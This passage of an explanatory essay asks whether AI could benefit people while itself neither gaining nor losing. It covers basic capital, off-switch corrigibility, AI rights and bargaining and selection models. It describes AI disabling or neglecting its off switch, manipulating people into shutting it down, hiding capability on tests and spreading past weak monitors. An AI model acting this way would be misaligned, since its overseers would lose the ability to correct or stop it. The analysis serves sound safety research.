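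Modest savings could be enough if the economy grew very fast. At a return of 30% a year, $10,000 would grow to almost $138,000 in ten years. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that in a rich enough world, even a tiny amount of redistribution might let people who own nothing live very well. Hanson has also proposed that people buy insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs.

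However, many people have little to invest. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, so out of every $100 in dividends, the other 90% would get $7. Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely, with most wealth going to the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

Governments could give everyone shares before that happened, a proposal called universal basic capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) discuss why a state might do this instead of handing out cash and letting people buy shares. One reason is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that wide ownership could protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, so each person's shares would also benefit other people. The state might have to limit sales, because someone who sold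 all their shares to pay a debt could be left with no shares and no job.

A deeper objection to Hanson is that laws protect property only while someone with power enforces them. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists their forecast's assumptions, including that property claims will hold indefinitely and on any scale, and that people will invest sensibly in a world where machines outthink them. Hanson would reply that robots who robbed people would make their own property less secure. But a legal system can reliably protect some owners but not others. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the government took Native American land.

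Robots or their owners would have less to gain from such a seizure if people held only a small part of the world's wealth. If humans owned 1%, taking it all would make everyone else only about 1% richer, which might not be worth the trouble. The danger would be greater if that 1% included something scarce, such as land and water that data centres needed. Hanson's argument is therefore most convincing if people remain a small expense and don't hold resources that others need.

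### A generous payment on someone else's terms

Suppose an insurance claims handler who earned $50,000 a year loses her job and now receives $60,000 from the state. She is better off, but when she had a job she could leave for another insurer or join a strike. Now the state is the only payer. If the government cuts her payment to $40,000, or makes it depend on moving to a cheaper town, she can complain and vote, but she has no work to withhold in protest.

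This has already happened on a small scale with Alaska's dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved it, to $1,022, during a budget crisis. The next year the state supreme court ruled that residents get only what the legislature approves each year, despite a formula in state law. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend of around $3,000, but the 2019 dividend was $1,606. Alaskans had some influence, since the dividend rose and no politician dared to abolish it, but they couldn't enforce the formula even by electing a governor who supported it.

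Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives the least, because citizens can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in the country. A public fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a firm leaves the country. With universal basic capital, people hold the shares and votes themselves. But one person's votes would have almost no effect, and millions of small shareholders might find it hard to act together, so a well-run public fund could give citizens more influence in practice.

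Trammell and Ho think a basic income may be less fragile than its critics fear, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people. They also describe an extreme alternative in which each citizen owns some equipment, such as a robot or part of a factory, with a switch to turn it off. Citizens could then stop production much as striking workers do. They offer the idea mainly to illustrate what direct control over capital could mean, and acknowledge that such switches would be very dangerous if done badly. A hacker who gained access to a million of them might be able to black out a city.

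## What is a commensal arrangement between people and AI, and does the idea hold together?

In a commensal arrangement, people would benefit from AI while the AI neither gained nor lost. The idea is consistent if AI is a tool with no interests, but the idea then leaves open who owns the tool and who still has a job. If AI has interests, a gain of exactly zero is hard to define or engineer, and possibly unfair.

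Nobody seems to have proposed such an arrangement by name. Writers who borrow from biology mostly hope for mutualism, in which both sides gain. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, for example, puts mutualism first among the ways people and AGI could coexist without a catastrophe. The closest use of the word "commensal" is in Gorman (2019), *What's in it for the animals?*, a study of British care farms, where people with problems such as depression or addiction look after livestock as therapy. Gorman calls some of these relationships commensal because they help the visitors and hardly disturb the animals, though the animals become little more than tools. The versions of commensalism between people and AI described here are therefore reconstructed from related work, and no author has defended them as a set.

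### Three ways for AI to gain nothing

| Version | Why the AI's gain is zero | Who has control | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool | It has no interests | Whoever owns or runs it | Employers decide |
| People compensate the AI | It has goals, and people make up for whatever helping costs it | People, as long as the compensation works | Employers decide, but AI costs them slightly more |
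| People live on the AI's surplus | It is so capable that it hardly notices them | The AI | People can work for each other, but the AI needs none of their work |

Most people probably think of today's AI as a tool. On this view, an AI agent gets nothing out of settling an insurance claim, just as a calculator gets nothing out of doing sums. Only some people control the AI, however. Mohseni points out that if AI has no goals of its own, the other party in the relationship is whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else.

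*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) models a person who can answer a question by investigating it herself, which takes effort, or by asking a chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. The more she asks, the worse she gets at investigating, so she asks even more. Hu-Bolz and Stovold consider this parasitic because the chatbot gains information about her and her surroundings while she loses a skill. But information benefits only someone who has a use for it. A thermostat takes in information too, and nobody thinks it benefits. The company that trains its next chatbot on her questions does profit, and she does lose a skill. Their model therefore gives more reason to doubt that people benefit than to doubt that the AI neither gains nor loses.

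Suppose instead that the AI has goals, or at least acts as if it does. Its goal might be to prove theorems, and every claim it settles uses computing time it could have used for that. People could replace that time, so that helping left the AI no better or worse off. But this would do little to protect the claims handlers' jobs. If a handler costs $12 per claim and an agent costs $1, the insurer would still choose the agent after adding 50 cents for the extra computing time.

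Exact compensation also gives the AI no reason to do the work well. If a careful decision earns the same computing time as a careless one, the AI will prefer whichever is quicker. The insurer would have to tie the compensation to quality, and somebody would have to check that quality, which brings back the problem of oversight.

In the remaining version, a far more capable AI pursues its own purposes and people live on what it leaves over. This works best for knowledge. If an AI invents a better battery for its own robots, people can copy the design without taking anything from the AI. Land and energy are different, because the AI can't cover a field with solar panels if people need it for food. If the AI has any use for the field, it loses a little by leaving it to people, who are then, strictly speaking, parasites. Mohseni accepts that an AI which wanted nothing people have could leave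 them as well off as they were before AI. But an AI that could outbid them for land, energy and materials might leave them worse off. People would have no control over which happened. They could still cut each other's hair and coach each other's children, but that work would give them no leverage over the AI.

### Making an AI indifferent to its off switch

The technical idea closest to compensated AI is utility indifference, which deals only with switching the AI off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it will usually achieve less of that goal afterwards. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI if it misbehaves. A very capable AI would try to take control of the explosives or the guard, so Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

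Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, work out the mathematics for a simple AI that acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed its off switch, and acts again. It maximises expected utility, a number for how good an outcome is by its own goals. The designers add a compensation to the utility of being switched off:

*compensation = expected utility if nobody presses the switch − expected utility if somebody does*

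If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and stopping is worth 4, the compensation for stopping is 6, so the AI gets 10 either way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the switch, and that disabling it beforehand would lower the AI's total by 1.

| | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 7 | 9 |
| Compensation of 6 | 10 | 9 |

The AI disables the switch unless it receives compensation. The compensation of 6 is only a term in the formula that the AI maximises, so nobody has to pay it.

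The compensation has to be exact. If the compensation were 8, being switched off would be worth 12, and the AI would have a reason to get someone to press the switch, perhaps by doing something alarming. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building AI that wants to be switched off, so that it would shut itself down instead of harming people if it escaped control. The paper acknowledges the danger that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off, but argues that this is less serious than it seems.

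Even with exact compensation, the AI has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when someone presses the switch takes a little extra effort. Suppose this effort lowers the AI's payoff by 0.01, and that without it the machines would keep going after a shutdown, an outcome worth −1,000. An AI that makes the effort gets 9.99 whether or not anyone presses the switch. If it skips the effort, the compensation rises from about 6 to 1,010 to cover the damage, so the AI gets 10 either way and does better by skipping it. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the AI gains and however great the damage.

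In the claims office, a lead agent might set up a dozen helper agents without connecting them to its off switch. The directors could then switch off the lead agent while the helpers went on refusing claims. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an AI might use the switch's parts for something else. Both failures are serious because they violate the first of three requirements that Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets for a solution: the AI should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent people from pressing it, and should not want to make them press it.

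An indifferent AI can also profit from the switch by controlling when it gets pressed. Suppose a coin toss gives the AI 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. If the AI builds a small arm that presses the switch on tails, the switch stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The formula therefore values continuing at 10, and uses that value to calculate the AI's compensation when the coin lands tails. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the compensation might fix this. They find the AI's neglect of the switch harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself.

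*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead describes an AI that knows it may be wrong about what is valuable. If a person reaches for the switch, this is evidence that the AI is about to do something harmful, so it has a reason to let the person decide. Such an AI benefits from having a switch, which makes the relationship closer to mutualism. But uncertainty alone doesn't ensure that an AI will accept being stopped. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

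Utility indifference is also much narrower than commensalism, because an AI could be indifferent to being switched off and still gain a great deal from what it did beforehand.

### An AI made by people has no obvious zero point

A biologist can find out whether egrets help or harm cattle by comparing cattle that live with egrets to cattle that don't. But AI would not exist without people, so it is unclear what it would mean to say that AI "neither gains nor loses" from its arrangement with them.

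| Compared with | Worth to the AI | The arrangement looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Being switched off | 4 | Mutualism, since both gain |
| Doing similar work for someone else | 10 | Commensalism |
| Having all the resources and no people | 50 | Parasitism, with people as the parasites |

Looking for an outcome worth exactly zero doesn't solve this problem, because adding 100 to every number in the table would leave all the AI's choices the same. Only the differences between the numbers mean anything. Comparing the AI's existence with its non-existence is even harder, because if it didn't exist, there would be nobody for whom things were better or worse.

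The best reply is to choose the comparison that suits the question. Mohseni wants to know whether AI and people benefit from cooperating, so he compares the AI's position with what it could produce if it had all the resources and no human help. He says this baseline concerns production, not where the AI came from. Someone who wants to know whether an AI has a reason to resist should look at what it could get by resisting. Someone who wants to know whether people treat it decently needs a moral standard, just as we ask whether a farmer mistreats dairy cows even though most of them would not exist without farmers.

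This reply makes the idea usable, but it also means that whether an arrangement counts as commensal depends partly on how people describe it. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether it neither gains nor loses overall.

### The AI's zero says nothing about its owner's profit

Suppose the insurer replaces fifty-five handlers, who each earn $60,000 a year, with AI agents that cost $300,000 a year in total. It saves $3 million a year and passes a third of this on to its customers.

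| Party | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Customers | +$1 million |
| The insurer's shareholders | +$2 million |
| The company that supplies the AI | +$0.3 million |
| The fifty-five handlers | −$3.3 million |
| The AI | 0 |

This is commensalism only if "people" means some people. The amounts also cancel out, so people as a group don't become richer until the handlers do something else useful.

A defender can reply that commensalism describes only the relationship between people and AI, and that taxes and public funds can change how people divide the gains. That is reasonable, but it makes commensalism only part of an answer. A stricter definition would treat the AI and its owner as one party and require both to break even. A city that ran an AI legal adviser at cost would meet this definition, but an insurer with shareholders would not. Few companies would build AI if they could only break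 even.

### People can benefit without having jobs

Egrets benefit from cattle without doing any work for them. People could likewise benefit from AI through cheaper insurance, better medicine or more free time, and never earn a wage again. The definition of commensalism allows this, so commensalism alone can't ensure that people keep their jobs.

An AI that gains nothing from its work has no reason to object if people take some of that work back. Suppose a law required a human to make any decision to refuse a claim. An AI tool would have no reason to oppose the law, and neither would an AI that people compensate exactly for what it loses by working, but an AI that earned money by refusing claims would have one. Commensalism therefore removes one possible opponent of employment protection, though employers who want to save on wages would still oppose such protection. This doesn't help people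 who live on the surplus of a far more capable AI, because they don't decide what the AI does.

### Unpaid work could exploit the AI

If AI has interests, people who keep all the gains from its work might be exploiting it. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that an economy run on AGI would by default rest on "unfree or bonded labor". The AGI could not sell its work, keep what it earned or refuse a task, and its owner could delete it for disobedience.

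The essay is mainly about economic growth, not AI suffering. Workers who can't keep what they produce have little reason to work hard or invent things, and owners may keep them from more valuable work elsewhere. The essay cites research that found abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86%. It's hard to know how much this applies to AI. Serfs had families to feed and lives of their own, while a developer can train an AI to do a job well without paying it. But Windfall Trust expects AGI to have some goals its developers didn't intend, and such an AI might well hold back effort.

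Companies already disagree about whether AI systems deserve protection. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that Anthropic was banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026) that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

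A person can share some of both concerns. A company can set rules for how customers behave without training its models to insist on their own welfare, although later models may read about the rules. A ban on cruelty is also compatible with commensalism, because it could stop customers from making models worse off without giving the models pay or a right to refuse ordinary work.

People can be exploited without being made worse off. This is a problem for the best defence of commensalism, which is that an AI that has lost nothing has no complaint. For example, a handler's work might be worth $400 a day to the insurer, but she might have so few alternatives that it can pay her just enough to make the job no better than staying at home. She loses nothing by accepting, yet many people would say the insurer was exploiting her. An AI with interests would get the same deal under commensalism. Designers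 could instead build an AI that likes the work, but then it would gain by working, and the relationship would be mutualism. Gorman also goes beyond commensal relationships and asks how care farms could benefit the animals too.

### Contract and property rights for AI

Several authors would rather let the AI gain, for people's sake as much as its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people and AGI are heading for a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A company that owns an AGI with the wrong goals will want to reprogram it or switch it off, and the AGI will want to prevent that. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, giving the people's payoff first:

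| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein would give AGI the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm it. People and AI could then make small trades that courts can enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. A treaty would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

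Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally only mean more trades were needed. But if either side discounted the future by more than 0.06% per trade, no number of trades would together be worth 5,000. With one trade a week, that rate is only about 3% a year. With thousands of trades a day, discounting would hardly matter, as long as the trades kept their value.

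Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this condition is the weak point. An AI could buy people's land and computers, and after that it would trade with people only if their work were still useful to it, so they would keep only the jobs that met that test. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep human work useful for a long time, but the most that people can earn falls as computing gets cheaper.

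People would also give up some control. An AGI with property could spend it on goals its makers dislike, and they could no longer reprogram it at will. In return, they could deter it with fines, which work only on someone with something to lose. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers it needs to exist. Nobody should be able to take these away, so an insurer would need its claims agent's permission to retrain it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a more flexible approach, in which lawmakers choose whatever bundle of rights and duties solves a particular problem. They might let an AI hold money so that its victims can claim damages, for example, without deciding what the AI really is.

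Windfall Trust answers some practical objections. Developers could receive a share of their AGI's earnings, so they would still have a reason to build it, and governments could tax wealthy AGIs as they tax wealthy people. It accepts that AGIs might consume half of everything, but argues that faster growth would eventually make up for this. If rights for AI raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, people's half would take about 71 years to match what they would otherwise have had. If growth rose from 5% to 10%, it would take about 15 years.

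### Symbiosis and governed mutualism

The philosopher Simon Friederich worries about a different danger. An AI that always tries to do what its operators want gives them enormous power, which he thinks somebody will eventually abuse. He suggests that liberal democracies could deliberately develop AI that does not answer to any particular operator. It would respect human and civil rights and resist anyone who tried to take it over, much as a good university or constitutional court does. In return, people would accommodate the AI's preferences, which might include particular market rules or kinds of art.

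Friederich's proposal deals with the owners of AI more directly than commensalism does, since directors could not simply order such an AI to violate their customers' rights. But an AI that can refuse a would-be dictator might also refuse an elected government that wants to correct the AI's mistakes. Much of the control would then lie with whoever shaped its values at the start. Friederich also recognises that democracies might have to develop this kind of AI before other states develop theirs, and that hurrying makes a catastrophic mistake more likely. He has since said that development may need to slow radically. His proposal addresses power but not employment, because an AI could respect everyone's rights and still do all the work.

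Chakraborty (2026) proposes mutualism under governance in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. People would get help with work, science and medicine, and AI systems would get data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. Institutions would monitor the AI and keep its actions reversible. Chakraborty tests the idea with equations that track human well-being, the level of AI development, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict.

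| Simulation | Coexistence (higher is better) | AI domination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of starting values for AI development and governance. About 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a state where neither side benefited much. Domination mostly followed when AI started out highly developed, which suggests that governance should be put in place early. The percentages depend on which starting values Chakraborty included, so they are not the odds of each outcome in the real world. He describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, not measurements.

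The simulations don't include employment either. Chakraborty expects some routine jobs to decline and new ones to appear, such as AI auditors and robot safety supervisors, but the model doesn't test this forecast. The low score for strict governance is also partly a result of how he defines coexistence. His index is high only if people, AI development and governance all do well, so a society that limited its AI development would get a poor score even if its people flourished.

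## Would such an arrangement last as AI grows more capable?

An arrangement in which people benefit from AI while the AI neither gains nor loses would probably not last once the AI stopped needing people, unless the AI wanted little that people also need. An AI that cared about people could keep them well off for longer, but then it would also gain from their welfare. No AI can yet manage without people, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and from other species. The models' conclusions follow from assumptions that the models themselves cannot test.

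### What an uncaring AI would concede

Mohseni models people and AI as two parties that divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The model treats the AI as if it had goals, since AI systems often behave that way, and assumes nothing about its inner life. People's payoff is:

*1 − e^(−sx)*

Here *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their payoff is about 0.632. This is their no-interaction baseline. AI makes resources more productive, so people can reach the same payoff with less. If *s* rises to 4, for example, they need a share of 1/4, or 0.25. (Mohseni's own illustrations often use 3.)

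The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources when people get enough to keep up their labour and institutions. Without these, it achieves only a fraction as much, and that fraction is its AI independence, θ (theta). It would achieve κθ with all the resources and no people, or κ(1 − *x*) if it cooperated and left people a share *x*. An AI that doesn't care about people gains from cooperating only if *x* is below 1 − θ.

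If the AI's independence is 0.5, it will concede up to half the resources. People need a quarter to be as well off as they were before AI, so any share for them between a quarter and a half leaves both sides better off. If the AI's independence is 0.8, it will concede at most a fifth, so no deal can bring people back to where they were.

People may also be able to impose costs on the AI if they fail to agree, for instance by cutting off its electricity. Mohseni writes this cost as γ (gamma), a fraction of what the AI could achieve with all the resources and full human help. It lowers the AI's disagreement point, meaning how well off the AI would be without a deal, so the AI will concede more:

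*largest share the AI will concede = 1 − θ + γ*

| AI independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Largest share the AI will concede | Result if people need 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Both sides can gain |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | People end up worse off than before AI |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | People can gain, but only at the AI's expense |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.21 | People end up worse off than before AI |
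| 1 | 0 | 0 | The AI concedes nothing |

At an independence of 0.8, people's ability to do damage (γ = 0.1) protects them but does not preserve mutualism. If they get more than 0.25, the AI keeps less than 0.75, although it could have achieved 0.8 in a world without them. In biological terms, people would be parasites, and the AI would have a lasting reason to get rid of the threat they pose. That threat also shrinks as the AI grows more capable. If people can do only a fixed amount of damage and the AI becomes ten times as capable, γ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which is too little to protect them.

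Capability doesn't otherwise affect these limits. An AI that is twice as capable achieves twice as much with people and twice as much without them, so cooperating still benefits it by the same proportion. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people, not just how capable it is. An AI that can write any program but needs people to build its chips and repair its power stations still has a strong reason to keep those people working.

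The formula gives the most that people could get, and they may get much less. If talks fail, people might lose land or energy they had before AI, so their disagreement point can be lower than their baseline. Suppose a breakdown would halve their pre-AI payoff to 0.316. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could hold them to roughly that, even if it could achieve nothing without them, provided they could still do their work on so little. In Mohseni's main illustration, both sides could in principle gain until the AI's independence reached about 67%. But the AI's bargaining power also grows, and people fall below their baseline at about 34%.

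### Where commensalism falls in the model

Mohseni does not discuss commensalism, but its position follows from his equations. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and they can't impose costs on it. It achieves κ(1 − *x*) with people and κθ without them. Leaving aside the case where people get nothing, these are equal when:

*people's share = 1 − θ*

The AI breaks even when people hold a share 1 − θ of the resources, where θ is independence. It gains from having people around if they hold less than this, and loses if they hold more. The arrangement is commensal only if the break-even share also leaves people better off than before AI, which requires 1 − θ to exceed 1/*s*. When *s* is 4, independence must be below 0.75. At 0.5, people hold half the resources and their payoff is 0.865, compared with 0.632 before AI. At 0.8, the AI breaks even if people hold 0.2 of the resources, but their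 payoff is only 0.551, so they are worse off than before AI.

Commensalism is therefore the best arrangement that people could get by trade alone from an AI that doesn't care about them. It is also fragile, because the AI would be just as well off without it. The share that people can hold without making the AI worse off shrinks to zero as the AI's independence approaches 1.

Competition could bring about such a deal without anyone aiming for it. Mohseni shows that if several AIs bid for people as partners, they raise their offers until people get 1 − θ and the winner does no better than the losers. This might not happen if the bidders were copies of one model or belonged to one developer, since they could bargain as a single party. Competition also raises the price of human help only while AI still needs that help. Two insurers may bid against each other for a good claims handler, for example,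 but they will stop once their AI agents no longer need her.

The limit on independence rises if AI makes people's own resources much more productive. If *s* were 20 instead of 4, people would need only 5% of the resources, and commensalism could last until independence reached 0.95. So it could last a long time if the share of resources people need fell as quickly as the AI's need for people. It couldn't last once an AI that didn't care about people became completely independent, because the AI would lose something by leaving them any resources.

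### How much a fully independent AI would have to care

Mohseni represents alignment as a weight, α (alpha), between 0 and 1. The AI gives a weight of α to people's payoff and 1 − α to its own goal. If it no longer needs people, they can stay above their baseline, with the AI content to have them there, only if α exceeds:

*minimum alignment = κx / (κx + 0.632)*

In this formula, *x* is the share that people need, here 0.25. For a capability of 10, the minimum is 2.5 / 3.132, or about 0.80. For a capability of 100, it is 25 / 25.632, or about 0.98. The more capable AI gives up ten times as much of its own goal to leave people the same share, so it has to care about them more. If the AI also had all the bargaining power, the minimums would be about 0.87 and 0.99.

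These numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so nobody could test a real system and find that its alignment was 0.98. The upward trend matters more. It depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which holds that the value of extra resources to the AI keeps growing relative to their value to people. If the productivity of resources in human hands grew just as fast, with *s* rising from 4 to 40 as capability rose from 10 to 100, people would need only 2.5% of them and the minimum would stay at 0.80.

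An AI might also care about something that only resembles human welfare. Suppose it had learned to raise satisfaction ratings, and people's actual welfare made up only half the weight in those ratings. In Mohseni's model, an alignment of 0.90 would then have the same effect as one of about 0.82, which is enough for the AI with a capability of 10 but not for the one with 100.

An AI that supported people because it cared about them would not need their labour in return, so it might protect their standard of living without protecting their jobs. The relationship would not be commensal, because an AI that cared about people would also benefit, by its own standards, when they did well.

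Some people would need this care from AI much sooner than others. If an AI needs advice about suspicious fires and any of sixty handlers can give it, they will undercut each other until each gets only what she would have had without a deal. They could avoid this by bargaining together. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing, and that group needs no care from the AI until the AI's independence passes 92%. Everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, so they need an alignment of 0.81 when independence is only 50%. Control over chips could therefore keep humanity in charge on average while most people lost out.

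### Agreeing on terms in advance

People could try to settle the terms while the AI still needs people. But an AI whose power is growing can't easily promise to honour those terms once it no longer has to. People may therefore stop its development even when both sides would gain from continuing.

Mohseni tests this with an example in which people decide whether to let an AI become more capable and independent. If the AI doesn't care about them, they halt its development in 65% of the later situations he considers, even though halting leaves both sides worse off. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because people already have a good deal and so have more to lose. It reaches zero only when alignment is above about 0.995. A binding commitment would solve the problem, but it would have to bind a party that might later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that people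 should set up such commitments while they can still halt development.

To halt at the right time, people also have to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that continuing is worth 100 to the AI. If tests detect 40% of attempts to hide capability, hiding is worth 60 on average, so the AI will hide its capability whenever the downsides of doing so amount to less than 60. The same applies to a well-meaning AI that values being able to continue. Mohseni infers that a rule based on capability alone would give every capable AI a reason to do badly on tests, and that hiding capability would not prove bad intentions.

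The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI would give it a reason to cooperate only while it gains from trading with people. Mohseni points out that laws protecting people after that would need an enforcer. If the enforcer were another AI, people would still depend on how much it cared about them.

### Which AI systems would spread

Even if developers built an AI that cared about people, less caring versions might replace it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection applies to AI because it requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. None of these conditions is biological. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new models on old ones, and customers adopt some models much more widely than others.

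Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AI, meaning AI whose behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival might tell its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies will copy it. Similarly, a company reviewing its budget is more likely to drop an AI it can easily switch off than one built into its daily operations.

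However, people do much of the selecting. Developers choose which models to improve and release, and customers can leave a system that harms them, so the process may be closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild. Breeding works only if the breeder can tell which animals have the right traits. Hendrycks worries that people will reward AI for seeming useful or truthful when they can't check whether it is.

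Mohseni's model shows how good that checking would have to be. Suppose AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves people a share of them, and an uncaring one leaves nothing but risks a penalty. Uncaring variants spread if:

*chance of detection × fraction of resources lost when detected < share that caring variants leave to people*

Suppose caring variants leave 25% of their resources to people, and monitors take half the resources of any uncaring variant they detect. If monitors detect 60% of uncaring variants, the average penalty is 30%, which is more than the 25% that caring variants give up, so uncaring variants die out. If monitors detect only 40%, the average penalty falls to 20% and uncaring variants spread. The penalty can be anything that shrinks the uncaring variant, including customers switching to another product.

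Monitoring is less reliable if AI does it, because uncaring AI may also take over the monitors' jobs. Suppose caring monitors would detect 60% of uncaring variants and uncaring monitors would detect none. Once uncaring variants made up more than about 17% of all AI, detection would be too weak to stop them. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AI systems they check.

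A single caring AI would not be enough either. If one AI supports people, every other AI with some concern for them benefits without contributing, so each has a reason to leave the support to another. The AI that provides it then grows more slowly than the rest. In Mohseni's main illustration, moderately aligned and well-aligned AI keeps people above their baseline on average until independence reaches about 78%. If uncaring variants can spread quickly, people fall below that baseline at about 36% independence.

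### When helping people helps AI survive

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests that idea with a model in which AI can spread faster by helping people, even though helping takes resources it could have used to copy itself.

Copies of one AI model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so a single fault can disable them all. In Lo and Zhao's model, people decide which copies to restore after such a failure. Suppose they restore only copies that help people, failures happen in 2% of cycles of training and use, and helpful copies grow 10% more slowly in a normal cycle. A family of models that never helps grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out, while a family in which every copy helps survives but grows slowly. The family that does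 best in the long run has 20% of its copies helping people, as insurance against failure.

If people offer only restoration, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is:

*p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + h) / (2a − 1)*

In this formula, *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is what a copy loses by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability *a*, their accuracy, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *a*. The AI's ability to recover on its own is *h*, as a fraction of what people can do for it. A negative result means no copies help.

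| Accuracy of people's choices | AI's own ability to recover | Share of helpful copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

The AI stops being helpful if people's accuracy falls to about 86%, even if it depends on them completely. It also stops being helpful if it can recover on its own about 20% as well as people could restore it, even if people never make a mistake. So AI can lose this reason to help people while it is still far from fully independent.

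People could do better by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times, for example with extra computing power. At an accuracy of 90%, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal growth would make up for what it loses by helping, and selection would then favour families in which every copy helps. But this would be mutualism, because both people and AI would benefit. In a commensal arrangement, people would give helpful AI only enough to make up for its losses, so it would grow at the same rate as unhelpful AI. If they gave nothing back, helpful AI would gradually disappear.

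An AI family can become less dependent on people by investing in its own backups and repairs. Helping people and investing in repairs both protect it against the same failures, and selection switches entirely to whichever gives more protection for the resources used, so the change can be sudden. AI can also outgrow people's capacity to help. If people can restore a fixed number of systems and the AI population grows tenfold, each system can expect a tenth as much help. An AI whose ability to restore itself was 3% of the help it could expect from people would then be at 30%, without any new technology. Growth wouldn't dilute people's help in this way if that help were a software fix that works for every copy.

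### Why people might stop rewarding helpful AI

People have to find out which AI systems helped them, and that takes effort. Suppose one insurer spends $1 million a year investigating whether its AI agents treat customers fairly, and replaces those that don't. Developers respond by building fairer agents. Rivals can buy the same agents without paying for any investigation, which lets them charge lower premiums, so the careful insurer may stop investigating.

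Lo and Zhao model a population in which some people check AI and others don't. If everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI equally, the checkers always do worse than the others and eventually disappear. If the checkers keep some of the benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it. Below that number, AI has too little incentive to help anyone, so there is little benefit to keep.

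In the model, people inherit these habits, and change comes over generations as some groups grow faster than others. Real societies can act faster. A government could pay inspectors out of taxes, so that nobody gained by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. Their argument is a good reason not to leave checking to individual customers, but it doesn't show that checking must decline.

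### Some helpfulness may not be enough

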